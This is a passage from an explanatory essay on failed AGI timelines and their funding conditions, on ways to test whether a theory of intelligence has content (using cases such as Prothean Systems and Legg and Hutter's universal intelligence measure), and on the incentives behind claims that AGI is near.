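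He qualified his estimate, writing that he might be wrong or deluding himself, that timing is hard to estimate for any software project, and that several research problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis, still needed solving. He believed he had enough experience to tell such problems from hopeless ones. His colleagues had implemented about 40% of the design, depending on how one measured it, though he warned that 40% of a brain does not do 40% of what a whole brain does. They had mostly chosen the parts that were useful for Novamente's paying customers.

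The weak point in Goertzel's estimate is the number of years. His range of three to eight years puts the cost between $15 million and $40 million, and even for that range he assumed that every problem has a solution of about the expected difficulty. In the terms Armstrong and Sotala later used, he budgeted for the "grind" (work that mainly takes effort) and assumed that the "insight" (the new ideas needed) would come.

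Webmind also makes it harder to believe that a lack of staff was the main obstacle. If its research team stayed at 45 people for three years, it put in 135 person-years. Thirty-three people over five years would put in 165, about a fifth more. Goertzel said Webmind had taught him a good deal, including what not to do, and a team in 2010 would have had faster computers and a more mature design. Still, he had already run one large project on an earlier version of the same design without producing toddler-level AI.

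Goertzel had spoken to several people rich enough to fund the whole project, and he understood why they hesitated, though many were interested. If they asked an AI expert at their local university, the expert would probably say that human-level AI was centuries away. Even Kurzweil predicted it for 2029, so an investor who believed him could wait until about 2025. Investors wouldn't read a book as long as his, and the conference papers didn't have enough room to settle anything. Goertzel concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would make people take AGI as seriously as they took space flight after the first satellite, but he couldn't build it without the money it was supposed to attract.

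Even a good untried design may need years of work before it does anything impressive. But investors had no way to distinguish Goertzel's project from others whose founders were equally confident, and they could not fund them all.

He had made conditional forecasts before. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)"; the Singularity is the point at which machines become cleverer than people and begin to transform the world. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at a conference in 2009 he said seven years were left, and ended by asking for money and C++ programmers. If the ten years were to start only when people really tried, all ten should still have been left. He may have been joking, but the countdown shows how easily people can start to treat a conditional date as a fixed one. 2016 passed without AGI, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating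 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that in September 2026 people were still arguing over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra qualified.

### What the later money bought

Goertzel's projects did get some money. In 2010 he expected funds for a handful of people to work on OpenCog full-time for two years, and graduate students at Xiamen University were already using it to control robots. In December 2017, his new company SingularityNET sold digital tokens to the public. According to the press release that FinSMEs (2017) published, it raised $36 million in less than a minute, and buyers had wanted to spend ten times as much. Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

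The sum was larger than even the Silicon Valley version of his 2010 budget, but it didn't test the forecast, because the buyers were paying for SingularityNET, a planned online marketplace where developers could sell AI services to companies. VentureBeat's *SingularityNET talks collaborative AI as its token sale hits 400% oversubscription* explained that it would use OpenCog and help AI programs from different makers work together. Rosa (2017), the founder of another AGI project, called it a "stepping stone" towards AGI in *Congratulations to Ben Goertzel on the success of SingularityNET*.

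The company opened its marketplace, and Goertzel's colleagues later began rewriting OpenCog as a new system, Hyperon, but neither is an AGI toddler. It is unclear how much of the $36 million went into AGI research. By 2020 Goertzel was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made the humanoid robot Sophia, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020). Nobody paid 33 people to work on CogPrime for five years, so his forecast remains untested. The token sale does show that he could raise that much money without an AGI Sputnik, at least when he offered buyers a product and a token they could trade.

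### A self-improving AI by 2010

Goertzel was once a director of research at the institute that grew out of Yudkowsky's early plans, which Yudkowsky published when he was 20. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that he wanted to create a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. Each redesign would make it better at the next one, until it was more intelligent than any human.

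He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. He chose these dates because he feared that people would soon use nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules, to make weapons that could destroy humanity, and he thought AI had to come first. He did not base them on how hard the task was. He guessed that, at the current rate of progress, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 and AI in 2020. His target was therefore a deadline, and he said it was not the most likely date. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the mailing-list message that announced the plan, reduced this to "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

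In the first stage, one developer would create a new programming language while Yudkowsky worked on the AI itself. He estimated that they would need only about $100,000 to begin, and $300,000 in all to be sure of lasting three years. But he wrote that two programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity, and that a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. He hoped that AI tools that made programming cheaper would attract open-source volunteers and a new industry, which would do most of the work.

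Within a year he had become much more ambitious. In a note added to the plan, he wrote that a private team might be able to build the seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. In January 2001 he told a mailing list, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it would need by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He argued that neurons are slow, so a brain has to do in parallel what a fast processor can do one step at a time.

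Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked where she could find the development plan, the staffing plan and the evidence. Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that he *thought* he knew how to do it, and that writing it down would take time. Before work could begin, he said, his institute had to obtain tax-exempt status, he had to make the design detailed enough for engineers to work on, and the institute then had to raise money and find the engineers. By his own account, the project lacked a detailed design as well as money, and the design had to come first.

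The Singularity Institute soon received tax-exempt status. Yudkowsky announced this in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, where he described the institute's long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he kept publishing design documents until 2002. Late that year, he decided that he had been badly mistaken.

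Six years later, Yudkowsky (2008) described the change in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that he had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." He had once believed that if right and wrong existed, a superintelligent machine would discover them and act accordingly, so making the machine intelligent would be enough. He had also compared himself with rival AGI projects, which seemed less careful than his own. He came to see that this comparison was irrelevant, because doing better than the others did not mean doing well enough. A group could be the best of all those attempting the problem, follow the rules of science and mean well, and still build something that killed everybody.

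Some in the field disagreed with his new course. In the comments, Goertzel said that thinking about AGI before trying to build it was already called theoretical AI research. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, doubted that anyone could make an AGI safe without a concrete design to study. He added that a small group attempting a harder version of the problem was unlikely to finish first. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) presented the organisation as a leader in studying the effects of advanced AI.

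Yudkowsky's early plans still affect how people judge his later warnings about AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that his record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, though its author admits to choosing the examples selectively. One commenter replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. Both could be right, since someone can identify important questions and still misjudge when they will be answered. Yudkowsky withdrew his 2001 claim because he found that he did not know how to build a safe AI. A large donation would not have solved that problem, and might have let him go further before he noticed it.

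### Why these forecasts could not fail

A forecast that depends on funding can be proved wrong only if the money arrives and AGI does not, so a forecaster who never gets the money can repeat it for decades. That alone is no reason to reject the forecast. A builder may also say that a bridge will take three years once the council approves the money, and people believe the builder because others have finished similar bridges and know how long each stage takes. Nobody had finished an AGI, and Goertzel could not point to a similar project that had gone to plan.

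Such claims are even harder to test when their conditions are vague. "If we really, really try" doesn't specify how much effort is enough. If a project receives half the money it asked for, or money for a related product, its founder can fairly say the condition still hasn't been met. Goertzel's 2010 budget was much better in this respect because it specified a sum, a team and a period.

Even a proper test might not have settled the argument. Suppose Goertzel had received the money, with his earlier estimate of an 80% chance of success in ten years, and had failed. He could have replied that he had always allowed for a 20% chance of failure. But a sceptic who gave him a 1% chance of success would have put the chance of failure at 99%, about five times as high. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should therefore, after the failure, give the sceptic's view a probability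 of about 83%.

One could also argue that a billionaire should pay without being convinced, because AGI would be so valuable that even a 1% chance of it might be worth $25 million. But many people can ask for money on the same grounds, and this reasoning doesn't help a donor choose among them. The donor would still need some evidence that this particular design had a 1% chance rather than one in a million.

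Interim milestones could provide that evidence. Goertzel promised that even a slow project would make "amazing, clearly observable dramatic progress" in three to five years, but he did not say what observers would see. He could have made a test of his own example, a virtual agent that builds things out of blocks on request. A funder might have paid a few programmers for 18 months to produce the agent. Outsiders would have chosen the instructions and arranged the blocks, and everyone would have agreed beforehand on what score would end the project. Comparing the agent with a simple program written for the task would have shown how much of the result was due to CogPrime.

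Goertzel had a reply to this, because cognitive synergy implies that the parts may achieve little until most of them are working together. If that is true, an early test could lead a funder to abandon a good design, and the funder would have to spend nearly all the money before learning anything. But synergy also implies that two of the learning methods, working on the same store of knowledge, should solve problems that neither can solve alone. That would have cost less to test, and a small team could have tried it with the code it already had. Murray and Yudkowsky could have reached their next milestones for even less money. Murray's was a program that handled syllogisms, and Yudkowsky's was a written design that an engineer could follow.

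### Compared with the price of a leading model

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A year later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. Companies rarely publish the cost of individual models, but the leading ones of 2026 probably cost at least as much. If so, Goertzel's entire five-year budget would pay for at most a fortieth of one leading model, and Yudkowsky's $300,000 for about 1/3,300. These training costs exclude researchers' salaries and failed experiments, whereas Goertzel's budget included everything.

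Goertzel would also have spent the money differently from today's LLM developers. Salaries would have taken about 86% of his annual $5 million, leaving some $700,000 for computers and the office. He thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that skilled programming was the scarce resource. Training an LLM takes enormous computing power but a relatively short program. A project with $25 million in 2010 therefore could not have taken the route that led to today's systems, however good its programmers were. A cheap design may still be possible, since LLMs may be a wasteful way to produce intelligence.

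Investors do fund alternatives to LLMs. AMI Labs, whose executive chairman is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is developing systems that predict how a situation will unfold and what an action will lead to. Singapore EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup* reports that AMI Labs raised about US$1 billion, roughly forty times what Goertzel had asked for. LeCun's reputation must have helped, but he also had prototypes. He said they flag a video as impossible if a ball in it turns into a cube or disappears.

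## How can a theory of intelligence look technical and say nothing?

An investor without a prototype to look at has to judge the theory, and it is easy to make a theory of intelligence look impressive. Its inventor can label parts of a program with words normally used about people, such as "understanding", "memory" and "goal", and readers will supply the everyday meanings themselves. Equations can have a similar effect on people who don't check them.

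### A routine called UNDERSTAND

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described how the names in a program can mislead people in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers choose a name for each part of a program, and the name doesn't affect what the program does. Suppose a researcher uses the name UNDERSTAND for his main loop, the code that the program repeats until it has finished. If he reports that the program is understanding when the loop runs, he has shown only that the loop runs. McDermott thought such a researcher might mislead many people, "most prominently himself", in a passage that Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

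McDermott called names of this kind "wishful mnemonics". His remedy, which the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) also quotes, was to give the loop a meaningless name, such as G0034. The researcher should then try to convince himself, or anyone else, that G0034 does some part of what people do when they understand. He can no longer use the name as evidence, so he has to point to something the loop does. If it takes in a new story and answers questions about it, he has an argument that doesn't depend on the name.

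The same remedy works on stored knowledge. Programs of the time stored facts as links between labelled points. For example, a link marked IS-A might join HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the stored fact becomes that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious". In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky proposes replacing all the suggestive names. Nobody could then tell whether the program was about happiness or apples, because the meaning had been in the English words, which only a human reader could understand.

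McDermott thought the General Problem Solver had suffered from its name too. The wiki page *General Problem Solver* quotes his complaint that the name had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead, which probably would have led few people to expect a program that could replace them at work.

Murray's MindForth still has some content when its special terms are removed. "Slosh-over" is an odd term, but anyone can describe the process without it. Without the label "True AI", however, MindForth is a small program that builds simple sentences.

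McDermott was criticizing his own field. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, who recommends the paper to programmers, notes that he admitted to the same mistakes himself. Another of these mistakes was to treat a list of the first version's faults as a finished second version, which discourages anyone else from doing the work. McDermott also wrote that most AI researchers were responsible people, and that other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

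The habit outlasted the programs he had in mind. Mitchell cites IBM's claim on its website that its Watson program understood "context and nuance in seven languages". She adds that researchers give benchmarks equally hopeful names. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt mention a test of "reading comprehension" based on news stories. Researchers who examined it found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions and only 2% required more than one. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors.

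Phil Agre, a critic of AI who had worked in the field, thought its vague vocabulary helped researchers but was not "a matter of conscious deception". In a 1997 passage that *wishful mnemonics* reproduces, he wrote that the practical aim of AI was to build systems whose workings people could describe in the language of minds. Vague words made a method seem widely applicable, even when each use depended on a wildly unreasonable assumption.

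### Equations that add nothing

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too in awe of mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 Americans online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. On a scale from 0 to 100, each of them rated the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and the other about job-seekers with criminal records. Eriksson added a sentence containing an equation to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

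On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. The difference was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social science and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 16 participants had medical degrees, too few to say much about that group. Experience reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 papers as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so they may not have read very carefully, and Eriksson acknowledged that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between the groups.

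Specialists also write mathematics that impresses or obscures instead of clarifying. Lipton and Steinhardt call this "mathiness", a word they take from the economist Paul Romer. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because reviewers tended to find them convincing. They take their examples from researchers they admire and from their own work. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the ones Adam was mainly for, and another researcher later showed that the proof was wrong. Adam still performed well in practice. A decorative theorem is therefore weak evidence that a system works, and a flaw in it is weak evidence that the system doesn't, so a reader has to look at what the system does.

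### Prothean Systems

Prothean Systems announced in late 2025 that it had surpassed AGI and built "Emergent General Intelligence". It did not publish the code it told researchers to use to check the claim. But it published a white paper, some other code and a demonstration that ran on its website, so the blogger who rebutted the announcement could compare the company's descriptions with its software.

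Prothean's central claim was that its system had solved all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in 0.887 seconds, or about two thousandths of a second each. ARC-AGI-2 has no set of 400 tasks; it has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks. Prothean also said that the benchmark had no training data, and the web address it gave for checking the claim did not exist. The address referred to the repository of the first ARC-AGI, which did have 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2*. Perhaps somebody confused the two versions, but anyone who had run the test would have known how many tasks it contained. A perfect score was possible in principle, since *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two untrained people had solved each task, but it would have been astonishing when the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%.

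The white paper described nine stages of compression, with names such as "Harmonic Resonance" and "Golden Ratio Weighting", and gave a percentage by which each one shrank the data. The percentages add up to 113, so if each is a share of the original file, the stages would remove more than the whole file. If each applies to what the previous stage left, about 27% of the file would remain, which is possible. The demonstration made a single call to lz-string, a free library that uses a well-known type of compression from 1984, and included none of the nine stages.

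A feature called "semantic bridging" was presented as a way to connect any two concepts. The code added up the number of letters in the two words, kept the last digit and divided it by ten to get a "similarity". This gives "cat" a similarity of 0.9 with both "kitten" and "cement", but zero with "kittens". A comment in the code described the calculation as "simulated". The program then displayed the first three, four or five words from a fixed list of eleven that began with "system" and "design", so it could never display the last six, which included "dignity" and "privacy".

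Prothean advertised another component, Guardian, as a firewall that validated every operation and kept the system aligned. It used three patterns to search the text for email addresses, card numbers and words such as "password". An email address added 1 to the threat level and a card number added 3, but the code treated any total below 5 as safe, so a message containing both would pass. The company also promised "no servers" and "zero uploads", but when the blogger typed a question about the system, the demonstration sent two queries to Wikipedia and exchanged ten messages with an online database.

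The white paper's mathematics had similar problems. It defined a "transcendence score", T, as a measure of "mathematical beauty and emergent capability":

T = (0.25C + 0.25(1 − M) + 0.3N + 0.2P) × φ mod 1

C is how well the system handles complexity, M is its memory compression ratio, N is "neural emergence" and P is the quality of its pattern recognition. Each lies between 0 and 1. The four weights add up to 1, so the part in brackets is a weighted average of the four. φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point.

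| Weighted average | Multiplied by 1.618 | Transcendence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| 0.62 | 1.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.80 | 1.294 | 0.294 |
| 1.00 | 1.618 | 0.618 |

If the average improves from 0.60 to 0.62, the score falls almost to zero. A perfect system gets about the same score as one with an average of 0.38. A reader can learn very little from the scores that Prothean reported, because a score of 0.6 could come from an average of 0.37 or of 0.99.

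Another Prothean formula gave the height of the system's "Radiant Data Tree". In programming, a tree stores data in nodes that branch down from a single top node, and its height is the number of links on the longest path down from the top. For a tree with *n* nodes, the formula was φⁿ/√5, rounded to the nearest Fibonacci number. (The Fibonacci numbers run 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it.) With six nodes, this gives about 8.02, which rounds to eight. A path with eight links has nine nodes, three more than the tree contains. With twenty nodes, the height would be 6,765.

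The expression φⁿ/√5, rounded to the nearest integer, gives the *n*th Fibonacci number. In some real data structures, the minimum number of nodes grows roughly this way with height, so somebody may have reversed a correct relationship. The blogger concluded from the prose style and code history that LLMs had probably produced most of the project.

### A definition with content

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", worked with Marcus Hutter on a more ambitious and much more mathematical theory than Prothean's. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they proposed a measure that would apply to any person, animal or machine. They reduced experts' definitions of intelligence to one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and gave each part of it an exact meaning.

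An agent is any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment is a rule that uses the same history to give the probability of each possible observation and reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

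The measure combines an agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is any one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Σ means adding up the results for all the environments.

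The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

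A reader can work out consequences from these definitions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would collect a great deal of reward in the chess environment and hardly any elsewhere, so its Υ is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation would score higher, because it could learn a little almost anywhere. In another example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs and gets more than five times as much reward over the two turns. Unlike the transcendence score, which can fall when an agent improves, Υ rises whenever an agent does better in one environment and no worse in the others.

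AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible Υ. At each step it considers every environment in E, gives more weight to the simple ones and to those that fit what has happened so far, and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. Hutter had proved by 2007 that AIXI comes to perform as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. He and Legg explained that no computer can run AIXI because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if one could, there would be too many possible futures to consider. They presented Υ as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test, and admitted that they did not know how well a human would score.

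Since each term is exact, critics can say which one they object to. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights, rejecting Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way. Another possible objection is that K depends on the programming language in which the "shortest program" is written. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But a difference of 20 bits could change the weight of an environment by a factor of about a million.

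AIXI does not show how to build anything, and in practice neither does its limited version, AIXItl. A practical system would need shortcuts, and finding good ones is most of the work of AI research. A founder who cites AIXI may understand it well and still not know how to make a machine that learns to stack blocks. On the other hand, engineers built LLMs without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence. An investor therefore has to ask separately whether a theory is rigorous and whether anyone can build what it describes.

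### A number that a training run can contradict

A scaling law explains much less than AIXI does, but researchers can test it by training a model. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) begins with the usual form, which people call the Chinchilla law after an earlier language model:

L = L₀ + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the size of the model, counted in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became. Researchers train a range of small models and choose the values of L₀, A, B, *a* and *b* that best fit the results. If *a* is one third, for example, making the model eight times larger halves the second term. Researchers can then use the fitted values to predict the loss of a new model from its planned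 size and amount of training data. The OpenEuroLLM researchers checked their laws against a model with 1.7 billion parameters that they had left out when fitting them.

*Predict before you train* (2026) describes an especially demanding test on models trained on particle physics data instead of text. The researchers fitted their law to 136 combinations of model size and computing budget, the largest of which used 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computing. The law had predicted the loss of all five to within one percent. The predictions could easily have been wrong, and the researchers would have known as soon as the first large run finished.

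In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), researchers used their scaling laws to choose the size and settings of a language model with 901 million parameters, then trained it once and got a loss of 2.943. The line of best results curved as computing increased, so extending a straight line from the small models would have given wrong predictions.

Some scaling laws do lose such tests. *Skaling* (2026) compares several of them on 112 training runs that used a lot of compute, after fitting each law only to runs that used less. The new law that the paper proposes had an average error of 0.6%, and the Chinchilla law's average error was 3.9 times as large. The Chinchilla law's error was highest, at 3.47%, when the balance between model size and data was close to the best one for the available compute. People who propose a law have an interest in its doing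 well, but others can repeat the comparison with their own training runs.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable. But in its own experiments, the laws held even for models with a few million parameters when researchers tuned the training carefully. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as useful only within controlled experimental conditions. Scaling laws also predict loss, not which abilities a model will have.

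### Questions to ask of a theory

McDermott's remedy is a good first test because it requires no special knowledge. The reader replaces each impressive term with a nonsense word, then asks what goes in, what happens to it and what comes out. K(μ) in *Universal Intelligence* would keep its meaning under any name, since it is the length of a shortest program, even though nobody can calculate it in general. Prothean's "Harmonic Resonance" would fail the test because nothing in the software corresponded to it. Held made the same kind of complaint about Murray's theory.

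If a theory includes formulas, a reader can test them on easy numbers. One test is to set every quality to its maximum and then improve one slightly, and another is to try the smallest case that makes sense. This takes about ten minutes with a pocket calculator, and it would have exposed the flaws in both the transcendence score and the tree. It should be especially useful to the kind of reader who was impressed by Eriksson's equation. Passing proves little, though, since a formula can give sensible results and have no connection with the software.

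It is harder to find out what result would show that the theory is wrong. A scaling law would be wrong if the measured loss were far from the predicted one. For AIXI, the result would be a flaw in a proof. A definition such as Υ can't be false in the same way, but it would have been a bad definition if it had made Deep Blue more generally intelligent than a program that can learn. An inventor who cannot name any such result may have a theory that fits whatever happens, such as one that says intelligence has "emerged" when the system does well and has not emerged yet when it does badly.

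If a theory comes with a program to run, readers can compare it with a trivial one. A program that picked words at random would have connected concepts about as well as Prothean's semantic bridging. Serious researchers can fail this test too. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a series of published improvements to neural networks for language, which their inventors had credited to clever new designs. When other researchers tuned every system equally carefully, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

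### Vague because it is young

These questions might seem unfair to new ideas, which are often vague before anyone has worked on them. McDermott would have had some sympathy with this objection, since he wrote that AI had always been on the border of "crackpottery" and that researchers were right to be proud of exploring weird ideas. He saw no other way to make progress.

Lipton and Steinhardt also accept speculation if readers can tell that it is speculation. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a way of training a neural network by switching off random parts of it at each step. The paper compared dropout with sexual reproduction at length, but did so in a section headed "Motivation", so a sceptical reader could skip the comparison and still judge the method. They are less happy with the paper on batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a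 steady range. It attributed the technique's success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift" without saying exactly how to measure the shift. Other researchers repeated this explanation as fact, although later work suggests that it may be wrong. Other people could still try both methods, whatever they thought of the theories.

An inventor with a half-formed idea can do the same by calling it a guess and asking for enough money to try it on something small. Vagueness becomes a serious fault when the inventor also announces a date for AGI or says that the machine already exists. Prothean's main fault, however, was making precise claims that were wrong, which the newness of a theory doesn't excuse. These included "All 400 tasks in 0.887 seconds" and the height of a six-node tree.

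Even with a list of questions, it is hard to judge whether a method is new, as Agre points out in a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics*. A new method usually comes with a new way of talking. It may also need several other new methods before it works on a real problem, and if its inventor uses existing ones instead, they can make it more like the old approach. Experts who call the result nothing new will be "wrong in some ways and right in others", and finding out which takes a lot of work. A reader who cannot do that work can still ask the inventor for the smallest program in which the new idea makes a difference.

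## What do people gain from saying that AGI is near?

Someone who says AGI is near may be trying to sell shares, may have honestly misjudged a hard problem, or both. Outsiders can rarely tell which. Honest error alone could explain many of the claims, especially those from people who had little to sell.

### People who did not see why others had stopped

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky explained how a field could fill up with overconfident people without anyone lying. In the 1950s nobody knew how hard general intelligence was, so researchers as able as John McCarthy tried to build it and found they couldn't. By 2008 equally able people knew their limits and worked on problems they could solve. Yudkowsky's example was Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. Most people who still set out to build AGI had not understood why the others had stopped.

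He illustrated the misunderstanding with a story that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tells about himself. At 12, Aaronson tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test. He finished the user interface and the code that splits up a sentence, but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. He had done the parts he knew how to do and assumed, without trying to deceive anyone, that the last part would be similar.

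Yudkowsky saw adults make similar mistakes. Programmers came to the AGI mailing list wanting to build a very big network of linked concepts, and young researchers thought of a design and could not give it up. He wrote that such people were "not ill-intentioned". Anyone could start a project without passing a test, so he did not panic when yet another person promised general intelligence in five years.

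His evidence was thin. He had met these researchers at a few conferences, and he judged their ability partly by how they talked and what they put on their websites. He was also a rival with a theory to advance. He marked people down for having started programming, because he believed that nobody should write code for an AGI before they had a theory precise enough to keep a self-improving program stable. AI Impacts later found that AGI researchers predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers, which fits his argument but doesn't show that the AGI researchers were less able.

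Even if Yudkowsky was right about the average researcher, he could not tell which projects were safe to ignore. Legg, for example, came from the same small field and went on to co-found DeepMind. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a breakthrough might bring researchers as capable as Norvig back to AGI. That has now happened, so his argument fits a lone inventor in 2026 much better than a leading AI company.

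### What a claim can bring in

People who say that AGI is near, sincerely or not, can gain a good deal, most obviously investment. GenesisAI, a small company in Miami, told investors in its *Supplement No. 1 to Offering Circular* (2022) that its mission was to build AGI and that it believed it was the only company with a practical approach. It ran an online marketplace for specialised AI programs. It planned to connect thousands of them so that they could buy services from one another, and eventually to add a "meta model" that would give each task to the most suitable program.

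The marketplace then had just over 35 programs, mostly for amateur investors. The company's example was combining speech recognition with translation to get speech translation, which is useful but still does only one job. It did not explain how making many such combinations would produce a system that could learn whatever a person can. According to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026) filed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, the company raised more than $5.3 million from more than 4,000 people between 2019 and 2024, or about $1,300 each. The SEC thought they were attracted by the focus on AI, the revenue forecasts, the rising valuation and the apparent demand from customers, so it is unclear how much the talk of AGI contributed.

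In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion with the stated aim of speeding up AGI research, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). OpenAI also had a very popular product, so investors had other reasons to fund it. But venture capital, which funds risky young companies, favours enormous promises. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and 19 of them fail, the last has to return more than twenty times its investment before the fund makes any profit. A founder who promises to double the money is of little use to such a fund, and Belsunces Gonçalves writes that venture capitalists openly encourage founders to overpromise.

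Founders can also sell tokens, as SingularityNET did. Buyers can profit without waiting for AGI by selling their tokens to someone more optimistic. Sam Altman co-founded Worldcoin, a project with its own token that offers digital identities and a financial network for "the age of AI". Belsunces Gonçalves objects that one of Altman's companies is therefore selling the remedy for a problem that another is creating.

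The press covers people who fear AGI as well as those who promise it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that a pause was not enough, and in May Altman warned the US Senate about the dangers. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world covered the debate. A small company can also use publicity to raise money. GenesisAI told investors that the *New York Post* and Yahoo Finance had recognised its founder, Archil Cheishvili.

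An ambitious goal also helps to attract recruits. Voss used his AGI workshops to look for employees, and Goertzel ended a conference talk by asking for programmers. Yudkowsky had at least one eager volunteer whom he considered hopeless. GenesisAI's advisers included a former dean of engineering at MIT and two Harvard professors, and the company repeatedly mentioned the two universities when appealing to investors. The Harvard professors specialised in subjects useful to an online marketplace, one in distributed systems and the other in business administration, but this expertise didn't qualify them to judge a route to AGI.

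Researchers can gain academic recognition, and Yudkowsky thought many were drawn by the applause awaiting whoever solved the problem. Publicising a problem can bring credit even if nobody solves it. For example, Belsunces Gonçalves credits Goertzel and Pennachin with coining the term AGI, although the name was not their idea. Critics can also build careers on the subject. The first Hype Studies Conference was held in September 2025 at the Open University of Catalonia, where Belsunces Gonçalves works.

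The last reward is political influence. Politicians are likely to listen to people who may be about to build the most powerful technology in history. Altman's Senate testimony gave him a chance to shape the rules for his own industry, though the senators also heard from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who told them AGI was not that close. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of a race with China has helped companies justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that President Trump endorsed.

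### Why a wrong claim costs so little

Most of these rewards come soon after the claim, but it takes years to find out whether the claim was right. By then the person who made it may have changed jobs, and the people who believed it may have forgotten it.

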